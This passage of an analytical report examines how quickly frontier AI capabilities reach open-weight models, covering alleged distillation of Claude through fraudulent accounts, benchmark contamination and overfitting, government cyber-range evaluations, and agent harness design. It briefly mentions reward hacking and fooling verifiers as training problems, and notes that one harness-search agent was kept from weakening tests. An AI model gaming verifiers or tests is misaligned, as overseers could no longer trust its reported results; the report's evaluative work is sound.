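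A company that trains frontier models can afford $2.4 million, so price alone doesn't keep it from distilling agents. Finding enough tasks may be a bigger obstacle. Millions of exercises with known answers exist, but each of 100,000 different agent tasks needs a working environment and a verifier that is hard to fool. SWE-Marathon has only 20 projects, and building 100,000 of that size would be an enormous job.

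### Anthropic's disclosure of February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges to them, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The shares below use the minimum figure for each company:

| Company | Exchanges | Share | Main targets |
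|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | agentic coding, tool use and orchestration |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 21% | agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | reasoning, grading against rubrics, and rewording politically sensitive queries |

All the targets Anthropic lists for MiniMax involve agents, so agentic coding and tool use made up most of the volume even without counting Moonshot's share. Distillation therefore extends beyond short answers. If an exchange is one request and one reply, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would equal 130,000 agent runs of 100 calls each. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

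Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from industry partners. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with these companies and argues for export controls on chips in the same post. OpenAI and Google have reported similar activity, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

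The three companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Babu's Reuters report, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*. In July, US officials alleged that Moonshot had distilled American models, including Claude Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes a sarcastic reply from Moonshot employee Randy Xian that the company must have trained K3 in the 15 days between the public releases of Fable 5 and K3. The timing is a good argument against the Fable 5 allegation, and Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. But that argument doesn't address the older Claude models in Anthropic's February disclosure.

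China's government rejected the July accusation and said the country's AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says distillation is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and legitimate, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission.

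Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. The operators' targets included software engineering and long-horizon tasks. The report also attributes 23 million exchanges to Moonshot over the same months. Some of these were requests from Moonshot's own customers that it passed to Claude. Moonshot saved at least some of those requests, but possibly not all, so the number of exchanges may overstate the amount of training data.

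### How much distillation explains

The US National Security Agency and two other agencies make the strongest claim. Their September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, reached a more mixed conclusion about the February figures. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to matter much. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges would total 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to noticeably improve a model's later training. For comparison, the fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. The estimate may be too high for agent runs, because successive calls repeat the same history, so there could be much less distinct text.

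Training a student model on many good outputs doesn't guarantee that it will perform well. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If so, a company that lost access to Claude might do nearly as well with an open-weight teacher.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the biggest gains now come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, which another model's outputs can't replace. It describes distilled examples mainly as a way to get a model started on a type of problem. DeepSeek showed with R1 that a model can learn to reason without them, though less efficiently. The harder problems are building varied environments, preventing reward hacking and reducing errors in the verifier. The essay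 adds that American companies buy worked answers from human experts, and that Chinese companies could do the same at a higher price.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise predicts that losing access to American models would set Chinese companies back only temporarily, and that small independent companies would suffer most.

These are good arguments that Chinese companies could manage without distillation, but weaker arguments that distillation saves them little time. A model's initial success rate can matter a great deal in reinforcement learning. If distilled examples raise the success rate on a type of task from one in a thousand to one in ten, the share of 16-attempt groups with at least one success rises from under 2% to 81%. Lambert accepts that distillation is probably very useful when a model enters a new domain, such as research-level physics. Anthropic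 reports, without giving figures, that distillation in its own experiments produced significant gains in agentic tasks, coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

ByteDance's leadership also seems to have believed that distillation saves time. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted that this would slow the company's progress.

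Just Security, which favours sanctions on the accused companies, concedes that the gain from any one campaign is hard for outsiders to measure. A clear answer would require comparing two otherwise identical training runs, one with the competitor's outputs and one without.

### Real skill and scores fitted to the test

A rising score shows that skill has spread only if the model can also do similar tasks it wasn't trained on. A model with a high score might fail at those tasks because of contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or answers were in the training data. If the repaired code from the postage example is on the web, a model may have memorised the change from "more than 50" to "at least 50" without being able to find such a bug. Contamination can happen by accident, and distillation can pass it on if the teacher model repeats a memorised answer.

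A model can overfit to a benchmark without seeing its answers. Suppose a quarter of a benchmark's bugs are boundary errors, like the postage bug, and a model can fix 40% of these errors. A developer trains it on 10,000 generated bugs of this kind, and it learns to fix every boundary error, which raises its benchmark score by 15 percentage points. The skill is real, but if boundary errors make up only 2% of the bugs in ordinary work, the model's success rate there rises by only 1.2 points.

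Fresh tasks can help separate these effects. Suppose a model scores 80% on a public benchmark and 60% on new tasks of the same type. The new tasks might be harder, so the tester also needs a reference model that had no special preparation for the public benchmark. If that model falls from 80% to 75%, about 5 points of the first model's 20-point drop come from difficulty, and the other 15 suggest contamination or overfitting. This method misses overfitting to the type of task, because the new tasks share that type. Detecting it requires different benchmarks or real work.

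Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because high scores bring them attention. Open-weight models were still far behind in April 2026 on some unusual tests, such as the abstract visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. But Lambert calls it naive to explain their progress by overfitting alone, since these models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure benchmarks that few developers would bother to train for. So it seems likely that much of the spread is real and that scores on the most popular tests exaggerate it.

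Epoch's estimate of falling costs has the same limitation, because it tracks the price of reaching a score, regardless of how much of that score comes from skill and how much from fitting. Lambert finds that the difference shows in use, where open-weight models handle long contexts less well and their users have to reset an agent's context more often than users of Claude or Codex.

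## Whether ability at long tasks spreads as fast

If open-weight models handle long contexts worse than Claude or Codex, as Lambert finds, they should trail the best closed models by more on long tasks than on short ones. Several groups have estimated how many months behind they are, with results ranging from about six weeks to eleven months. The estimates differ partly because the groups used different tests, and partly because "months behind" can mean two things.

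### Looking back and looking forward

Most estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models take an open-weight model, look back to when a closed model first scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. Suppose the best closed model scored 50 in January, 60 in April and 80 in July, and the best open-weight model scored 60 in August. By this method, the lag in August is four months.

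A forward-looking estimate measures the time from the July model until an open-weight model reaches 80. If open-weight scores rise by 10 points every four months, that will happen the following April, so the lag is nine months. This estimate requires a forecast, and it is longer than the backward-looking one because it includes the big jump closed models made in July, which open-weight models haven't matched yet.

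### Overall scores

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's earlier figure, from data up to October 2025, was three months, or about 7 points. Mozilla also reported a four-month lag, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

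The ECI uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

The ECI also estimates how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. But it summarizes each model's general ability in a single score, so a model could score well and still be weak at long tasks.

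The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) estimated how far Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, lagged behind closed models. On the ECI, the closed models with the nearest scores were GPT-5.3-Codex, 5.3 months older, and GPT-5.4 Pro, 4.4 months older. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag was only about a month and a half. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, so the choice of tests may partly explain Kimi K3's good result.

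Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated how long Chinese models would take to match it. Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score was 161, compared with 155.5 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. On Moonshot's trend, its models would reach 161 in late December, a lag of 8.6 months. The trend for all Chinese models gives a lag of 11 months.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares models on four tests of agents, including Terminal-Bench 2.1. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, but Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They cite Anthropic's better products and the limits of benchmarks as reasons.

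### Public and private tests

Developers can train towards a public benchmark more easily than one whose tasks are secret. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared the two kinds. For each threshold, such as 50% or 55%, it measured the time between a closed model first crossing it and an open-weight model doing the same. The most recent lags were four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

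This suggests that part of the apparent catching up comes from fitting models to known tests. But hosting faults may also lower open-weight models' scores on private tasks, because testers often keep those tasks secret by running the models through outside companies that promise not to store data.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar result when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was about two months behind closed models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which it had fixed in advance. Faulty hosting is unlikely to explain this result, because CAISI ran the model on servers it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

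CAISI gave every model the same simple ReAct harness and token budgets in its agent tests. On the public SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which agents rewrite a command-line program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Rewriting a whole program is probably a longer job than a typical SWE-bench repair, so the wider gap could come from the length of the task as well as from the test being unpublished.

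### The closest paired comparison

The best attempt to compare short and long tasks is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI used 70 narrow tasks, each covering a specific skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

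AISI tested long tasks with cyber ranges, simulated computer networks that an agent has to break into and take over. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps in sequence. AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was 4.3 months older, but got only as far on the range as Opus 4.5, which was 6.7 months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks, a lag of five months, but did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber work.

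GLM-5.2's extra lag on the range is therefore 2.4 months, which is the time between the releases of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The estimate can only change by whole gaps between releases, so the real difference could be noticeably smaller or larger. AISI also considers the range results weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the stall doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Starting the model just after the step where it stalled could help show which, much as Zhao restarted Qwen3-8B halfway through a chain of numbers. If GLM-5.2 then got as far as Opus 4.6, a missing skill would be the likelier explanation.

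### GLM-5.2 on long programming tasks

GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), built it for long tasks. According to The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026), Z.ai extended its training with a million-token context to work such as large-scale implementation and complex debugging. The results (in %) depend heavily on the test:

| Test | Tester | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
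| FrontierSWE | Z.ai | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| SWE-Marathon | Z.ai | 13 | 26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | CAISI | 75.3 | 87.1 |
| PortBench | CAISI | 41.7 | 60.7 |

WinBuzzer's *GLM-5.2 Tops Open-Weights AI Ranking as Coding Race Tightens* (2026) gives the FrontierSWE scores, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that GLM-5.2 scored only half as high as Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon. The Decoder doesn't name the harnesses Z.ai used, so a difference in harness could explain part of either result. CAISI probably used its ReAct harness again, since its scores for GPT-5.5 match those in its DeepSeek evaluation.

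FrontierSWE's projects take hours to dozens of hours, and SWE-Marathon's are generally longer, so the results fit the idea that open-weight models fall further behind as tasks get longer. But if Z.ai made the usual five attempts at each of SWE-Marathon's 20 projects, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 13 of 100 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 26. That difference is just large enough to make chance alone an unlikely explanation.

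Even a real difference of this size doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag. If a project takes 200 steps and the agent can't repair its errors, success rates of 26% and 13% correspond to step accuracies of about 99.3% and 99.0%. On a 20-step task, the same two models would succeed 87% and 82% of the time. An older closed model with GLM-5.2's step accuracy would match its score on both tasks, so the lag in months would be the same for both. Measuring the lag on SWE-Marathon would require knowing when a closed model first reached 13%.

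CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes closer to giving such a date. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was significantly worse than Opus 4.6, so it was more than four months behind on that test. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

### Kimi K3 and later models

When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If attempts are independent, a model with a 10% success rate needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with two for a model with a 70% success rate.

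Kimi K3 also lacked some of the necessary skills. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, it failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, found that Kimi K3 did well on narrow tasks and was the first open-weight model to solve one of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, a few months after the first closed models did. Irregular concludes that the remaining gap has less to do with basic knowledge than with working reliably over long periods and recovering from setbacks. It judged this from the runs and did not measure the two causes separately.

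Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported results from three new ranges with stronger defences. Mythos 5 dates from June 2026, so the lag on these long tasks is about four to five months. AISI says the gap has broadly held since July.

Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 ran in the same agent setup, according to *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026). On one range, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three of ten runs and Mythos 5 finished two (AIAIAI.FYI, *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). With so few runs, the true success rates could still differ widely. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%.

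Neither model finished the hardest range, Zero Energy. A week earlier, AISI had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both OpenAI models finished it in every completed run, although a setup error had given them extra access at the start. When Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, Willison (2026) noted that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 53. A model can therefore lead a rival on a popular index and still fail a long task that the rival completes.

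Amazon's open-weight model Ergo, from 1 December, passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Without older closed models' scores on the same test, this gap doesn't show how many months Ergo is behind, so it adds little to the comparison.

### METR's time horizons

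METR's time horizon measures task length directly, but METR has published few results for open-weight models. In mid-2025, it tested six DeepSeek and Qwen models in its Triframe harness. The best of them, an updated DeepSeek-R1, had a 50% horizon of 31 minutes, close to the 29 minutes of a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released seven months earlier. The confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1 ran from 13 to 64 minutes, a range that includes the horizons of closed models released from 3 to 11 months earlier. METR also spent only about a day trying to improve each model's performance, so a better harness might have raised the results.

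The most recent open-weight model METR lists is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its horizon was about an hour, close to that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out eight months earlier. On Epoch AI's index, it falls between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, which came out seven months before Kimi K2 Thinking. In this case, the lag on long tasks was at most slightly longer than the overall lag.

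### How large the extra lag is, and what explains it

Open-weight models trail by an estimated two months or so more on long tasks than on narrow ones, though the extra lag could be anywhere from zero to four months. The estimate depends mostly on AISI's comparison, which covers one field and few ranges, and AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities.

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an extra lag of two months means an open-weight model can handle tasks about two thirds as long as it otherwise could. GLM-5.2's full lag of 6.7 months on the range would mean it can handle tasks a little over a quarter as long as the best closed model can.

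Harness quality probably isn't the main cause of the lag, since CAISI found large gaps even when every model used the same harness. But on PolyWorkBench, Opus 4.8 beat GLM-5.2 in Claude Code and lost to it in Codex, so a comparison in a single harness could make the lag look too long or too short.

Test design may explain more than task length does. The difference between public and private benchmarks is about four months, twice the estimated effect of task length. Long tests are often new or unpublished, so a model fitted to familiar tests would do worse on them even if length were no problem. This objection applies less to AISI's comparison, because both the narrow tasks and the ranges are AISI's own.

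The rest of the extra lag is probably a real weakness in the models, whether in particular skills or in keeping to a long plan. Further training seems able to reduce it quickly. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as Kimi K3 with more training after the initial phase and says it improved most on tasks requiring repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. Moonshot released it just over three months after Kimi K3.

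## How hard a good harness is to build or copy

A company's lead in long tasks would last longer if good harnesses were scarce. They could be scarce because they are hard to build, because they are hard to copy, or because they work well only with assets that competitors lack, such as private tests. Public evidence counts against the first two explanations and partly supports the third.

### Open-source and minimal harnesses

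Most well-known harnesses are open source. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compared the code of eleven, about four million lines in total, using an unofficial copy only for Claude Code. All eleven used hand-written loops instead of a general-purpose agent framework such as LangChain. They searched code with ordinary text search instead of embeddings, a technique for finding passages with similar meaning. Any competent team of programmers could reproduce these loops and searches.

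Companies also build on one another's work. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Qwen Code began as a copy of Google's Gemini CLI and now has a more comprehensive system of hooks, the points where users can attach their own commands, than Gemini CLI. Barbaste and colleagues found that within one quarter of 2026, OpenAI's Codex adopted Claude Code's hook names word for word. Codex also gained a tool that imports a user's Claude Code sessions and settings.

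On some coding benchmarks, a very small harness comes close to an elaborate one. With Claude Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-swe-agent scored less than a point below OpenHands. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2. A harness whose only tool ran commands scored 69.7%, two tasks out of 89 behind Codex at 71.9%, and ahead of Terminus 2 at 62.9% and OpenCode at 47.2%. Barbaste and colleagues argue that the extra code in commercial harnesses mainly provides safety, recovery, cost control and room for extensions. These may matter more in a job that lasts days than in a benchmark.

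A small fault can still ruin a harness's results. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested harnesses on 350 programming tasks. With a basic connection between one harness and the benchmark, the model GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks, and in 69% of them the benchmark couldn't apply the submitted change to the project's code. With a proper connection, the same model solved 71.2%. Several ready-made harnesses worked well with this model. Five of the six tested scored between 68.7% and 73.1%, and the sixth scored 62.9%.

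### A harness for small models

A minimal harness is enough only if the model can manage most of the work itself. Wang and Huang (2026) describe Mingbird, an open-source harness for models with one to nine billion parameters, which are small enough to run on a home computer. When the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks the files against the model's report of its work and runs any tests in the working folder. If a check fails, the model has to keep working.

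They ran four models in four harnesses on 18 tasks, such as cleaning data or fixing a bug, for a total of 288 runs. The scores give partial credit and are out of 100:

| Model size (parameters) | Mingbird | Goose | OpenCode | agent-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 82.1 | 27.1 | 1.7 | 24.7 |
| 4 billion | 87.6 | 80.1 | 46.5 | 70.6 |
| 12 billion | 90.6 | 77.2 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| 35 billion | 94.1 | 67.9 | 89.6 | 9.2 |
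| Average | 88.6 | 63.1 | 47.9 | 40.5 |

The smallest model did better in Mingbird than the largest did in Goose. In the other three harnesses, the smallest model usually stopped early, and 53 of its 54 runs there ended within two minutes, although the limit was at least 90 minutes.

Wang and Huang wrote the tasks themselves and ran them on Windows. Mingbird targets Windows, but the other harnesses were not mainly designed for it. They also attribute agent-mini's result with the largest model to a failed integration. A better-controlled experiment used 18 different tasks and changed only Mingbird's checks on finished work. Switching off five of the six checks lowered the smallest model's average from 86.1 to 71.0. In a separate test, adding an instruction to check the work to every harness's prompt did not close the gap between Mingbird and the others.

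Mingbird has about 12,000 lines of Python, and its checks are easy to understand and copy. But widely used harnesses had not solved these failures, so a particular model can lack a good harness even when one would not be especially hard to build.

### The exposure of Claude Code's source

At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Companies usually release such programs in a compressed form that is hard to read, but version 2.1.88 included a source map, a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. TechSpot reports that people could use the file to reconstruct about 512,000 lines, and that copies appeared on GitHub within hours. By the time Anthropic removed the package, developers had copied it more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

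The exposed code covered the agent's architecture, its connections to tools and the logic that runs its actions (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that it did not include the parameters of the Claude model. Anthropic said that no sensitive customer data had leaked and blamed human error in packaging. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025.

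It is much less clear whether the leak improved anyone's product. Developers soon produced rewrites, including ultraworkers' *claw-code*, a Rust version that runs with an Anthropic API key, so its users still pay Anthropic for the model. Nobody seems to have published a test comparing the performance of such copies with the original. Codex's use of Claude Code's hook names is weak evidence that the leak helped, because users write hooks themselves and already knew the names.

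A perfect copy of Claude Code would have gained little on Terminal-Bench 2. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) lists leaderboard results in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in the open-source Terminus 2. Claude Code may be better at the work its customers do, but on PolyWorkBench it suited Opus 4.8 and not GLM-5.2, so a company with a different model might have had little reason to copy it.

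The leak also revealed more about the finished product than about how to improve it. A source map covers the code in the released program, so it wouldn't normally contain the company's evaluation tasks or records of failed runs.

### Automatic harness search

If a model can improve a harness by itself, skilled harness engineers matter less. The best-known result is a rise from 69.7% to 77.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 with the model fixed, which Zhang and colleagues cite in support of their thesis about harnesses. It comes from Lin and colleagues, who started from the one-tool harness and used GPT-5.4 in every role. Each round of their search had these steps:

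1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks at least twice.
2. A second agent reads the trajectories and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness, which consists of separate files for prompts, tools, memory and other parts. For each edit, it records the evidence, the suspected cause, and which tasks the edit should fix or might break.
4. The agent attempts the tasks again. The program compares the results with the predictions and reverses edits that didn't work.

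The editing agent couldn't change the model or the verifier, so it couldn't raise the score by weakening the tests. The search ran for ten rounds over about 32 hours, and Lin and colleagues report the best harness it produced.

That harness had a much larger command tool, which displayed hints from files near the one in use. It also forced a final check before the agent could stop, and its memory held 12 lessons from earlier failures. Adding only the memory to the original harness raised its score to 75.3%, while adding only the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. The editing agent was better at predicting improvements than damage. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix started passing, five times the rate for random guesses, but it predicted only 11% of the tasks its edits broke.

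The gain of 7.3 points probably overstates the improvement, because the search used the same 89 tasks for development and for the final score. Choosing the best of ten rounds also tends to inflate the gain, because it favours rounds that scored well by luck. If ten equally good harnesses had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best score would, on average, be about three points above the harness's true level.

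Lin and colleagues also tried the harness with three models from other companies, and their scores rose by 5.1 to 10.1 points. But these models were tested on the same 89 tasks, so lessons specific to those tasks could have helped them too. On SWE-bench Verified, which was not used in the search, the success rate rose only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks out of 500, although the agent used 12% fewer tokens.

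Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether the same computation would do more good if the agent simply made more attempts. They gave each method five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows average success rates (in %) for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the column with tests, a task counts as solved if any attempt passed:

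| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt in the original harness | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3 | 82.0 |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3 | 87.1 |
| Improving one harness for all tasks | 67.4 | 79.0 |
| Improving a harness for each task | 71.8 | 85.6 |

An equal-compute baseline matters because a harness search also gives the agent repeated attempts at a task. An agent with a 40% chance of solving a task has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five tries, even if its harness never changes. Anyone comparing a five-round search with a single attempt would mistake that gain for an improvement in the harness. Giving the unchanged harness five attempts too corrects for this.

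But extra attempts cost money on every new task, whereas a better harness can be reused. Lin and colleagues' search took at least 1,780 attempts. Spread over 100,000 future tasks, that is fewer than two attempts per hundred tasks. Making five attempts at each task instead of one would add 400,000. For a company with that much similar work, the cost of the search matters less than whether the harness improves results on new tasks.

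Wang and colleagues tested this by developing the harness on 45 tasks, choosing the best version on another 10 and scoring it on the remaining 34. The average score was 63.2% both before and after development. This is a serious objection to the claim of general improvement, but 34 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of a few points. Their search was also weaker than the original, with five rounds instead of ten, one attempt per task in each round, and no agent looking for ideas in public code.

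Harness search helped on two sets of long games. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent in an unfamiliar visual game without explaining the rules, and scores progress and the number of actions. Over 25 games, letting the agent rewrite its harness as it played raised the score from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. The agents wrote tools for comparing screens and tracking routes, among other things. On five EdgeBench games with a 12-hour limit, the average rose from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. The methods compared had the same budget.

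Wang and colleagues suggest that games suit harness search because they leave plenty of room for improvement, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback. Each harness was fitted to one game, so we don't know whether it would help elsewhere. But the result suggests that a strong model can build some of what it needs during a task, which would make ready-made harness code less valuable.

Automated search doesn't always produce a harness as good as those built by hand. Zheng and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' search method to improve the weakest ready-made harness they tested. Its success rate with GLM 5.1 rose from 62.9% to 65.7%, still below the other five, and the cost of a full run rose from $86 to $190. They used an inexpensive model to propose the changes, so a stronger one might have done better.

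### What does not come with the code

A copied harness may lack the original's private tests. Wang and colleagues' shared-harness search raised GPT-5.4's success rate on single attempts from 75.9% to 78.6% with tests, but lowered it from 75.3% to 69.7% without them. A company that wants to keep improving a harness for its own work therefore needs a reliable verifier for that work. Some successful agents may also depend on unpublished parts. ForgeCode, a coding agent, scored 81.8% on Terminal-Bench 2 with Opus 4.6, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with its public code alone.

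Records of past failures also help. Lee and colleagues gave a model the code of earlier harnesses and asked it to write better ones for classifying texts. When the model had only the code and scores, the harnesses it proposed had a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries of what had happened raised the median only to 34.9%, but access to the full records raised it to 50.0%.

But the search produced those records itself, so any competitor with the same tasks could produce similar ones. Records of real customers' work over several years would be much harder to replace, though none of these experiments measures their value. The lessons drawn from such records can also be very short. A competitor that obtained the 12 lessons in Lin and colleagues' harness wouldn't need the thousands of pages they came from. Failure records are therefore more useful for making the next improvement than for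 keeping competitors from copying the last one.

Knowledge of a particular organisation is harder to transfer. The online shop in the postage example might always charge postage to certain islands, a rule that only its staff know. A harness from another shop wouldn't contain that rule, so an agent using it could break the rule while passing every test. But this knowledge belongs to the shop, not to the company that sells the harness, and the shop can write it down and give it to any agent.

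Trials can also be expensive, but reading the code can't replace them. In Mingbird, a safety filter blocked every Python program that contained the word "format", because the word can also be a command to erase a disk. Wang and Huang discovered this only when they ran the agent on test tasks.

Trials on short tasks are affordable. A full run of Zheng and colleagues' 350 tasks with GLM 5.1 cost between $86 and $525, depending on the harness. The run with the OpenClaw harness cost $338, so a search with ten rounds and two attempts per task would cost about $6,800, plus the cost of analysing failures and rewriting the harness.

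Comparing harnesses is more expensive on longer tasks. Suppose each attempt costs $200, the price of Anthropic's six-hour run to build a program for making games, and succeeds about 30% of the time. Distinguishing a five-percentage-point improvement from chance would take roughly 650 attempts, or about $130,000, per harness. A large competitor could easily afford one such comparison, but a small team could not afford one for every idea. If good harnesses are scarce anywhere, it is probably in work where each attempt takes hours and there is no inexpensive way to check whether it succeeded.

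### Effects on the market

Gundlach and colleagues speculate that harnesses could either increase or reduce concentration in the AI industry, and they think an increase is more likely. They expect harnesses to help expensive models more than cheap ones and to cost more to develop as they become more complex. A company may also gain an advantage by training its models in its own harness. However, if good harnesses are cheap to produce, they could let inexpensive models do work that now requires a leading one, which would weaken the largest AI companies.

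The evidence so far doesn't support the idea that more expensive models benefit more from a good harness. Mingbird's advantage was largest with the smallest model. The harness found by Lin and colleagues' search raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 10.1 points, but GPT-5.4's by only 2.3 points at two other reasoning settings. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the more expensive Opus 4.8 gained twice as many points as GPT-5.6 Terra, although both scores rose by about 80%.

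Rising development costs are a better argument for concentration, at least for long tasks. But a harness that is expensive to develop can still be free to use. Lee and colleagues published the harness their search produced for Terminal-Bench 2, and anyone can run it with their own model.

Gundlach and colleagues also worry that a model trained for one harness could work less well in others. Its developer could then favour its own products, much as Apple can favour its own apps in the App Store. For now, switching harnesses seems to be getting easier. Codex has an import tool, and Barbaste and colleagues found that OpenHands can run Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI interchangeably. But customers still depend on the few companies that supply the leading models.

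## Which parts of a harness last as models improve

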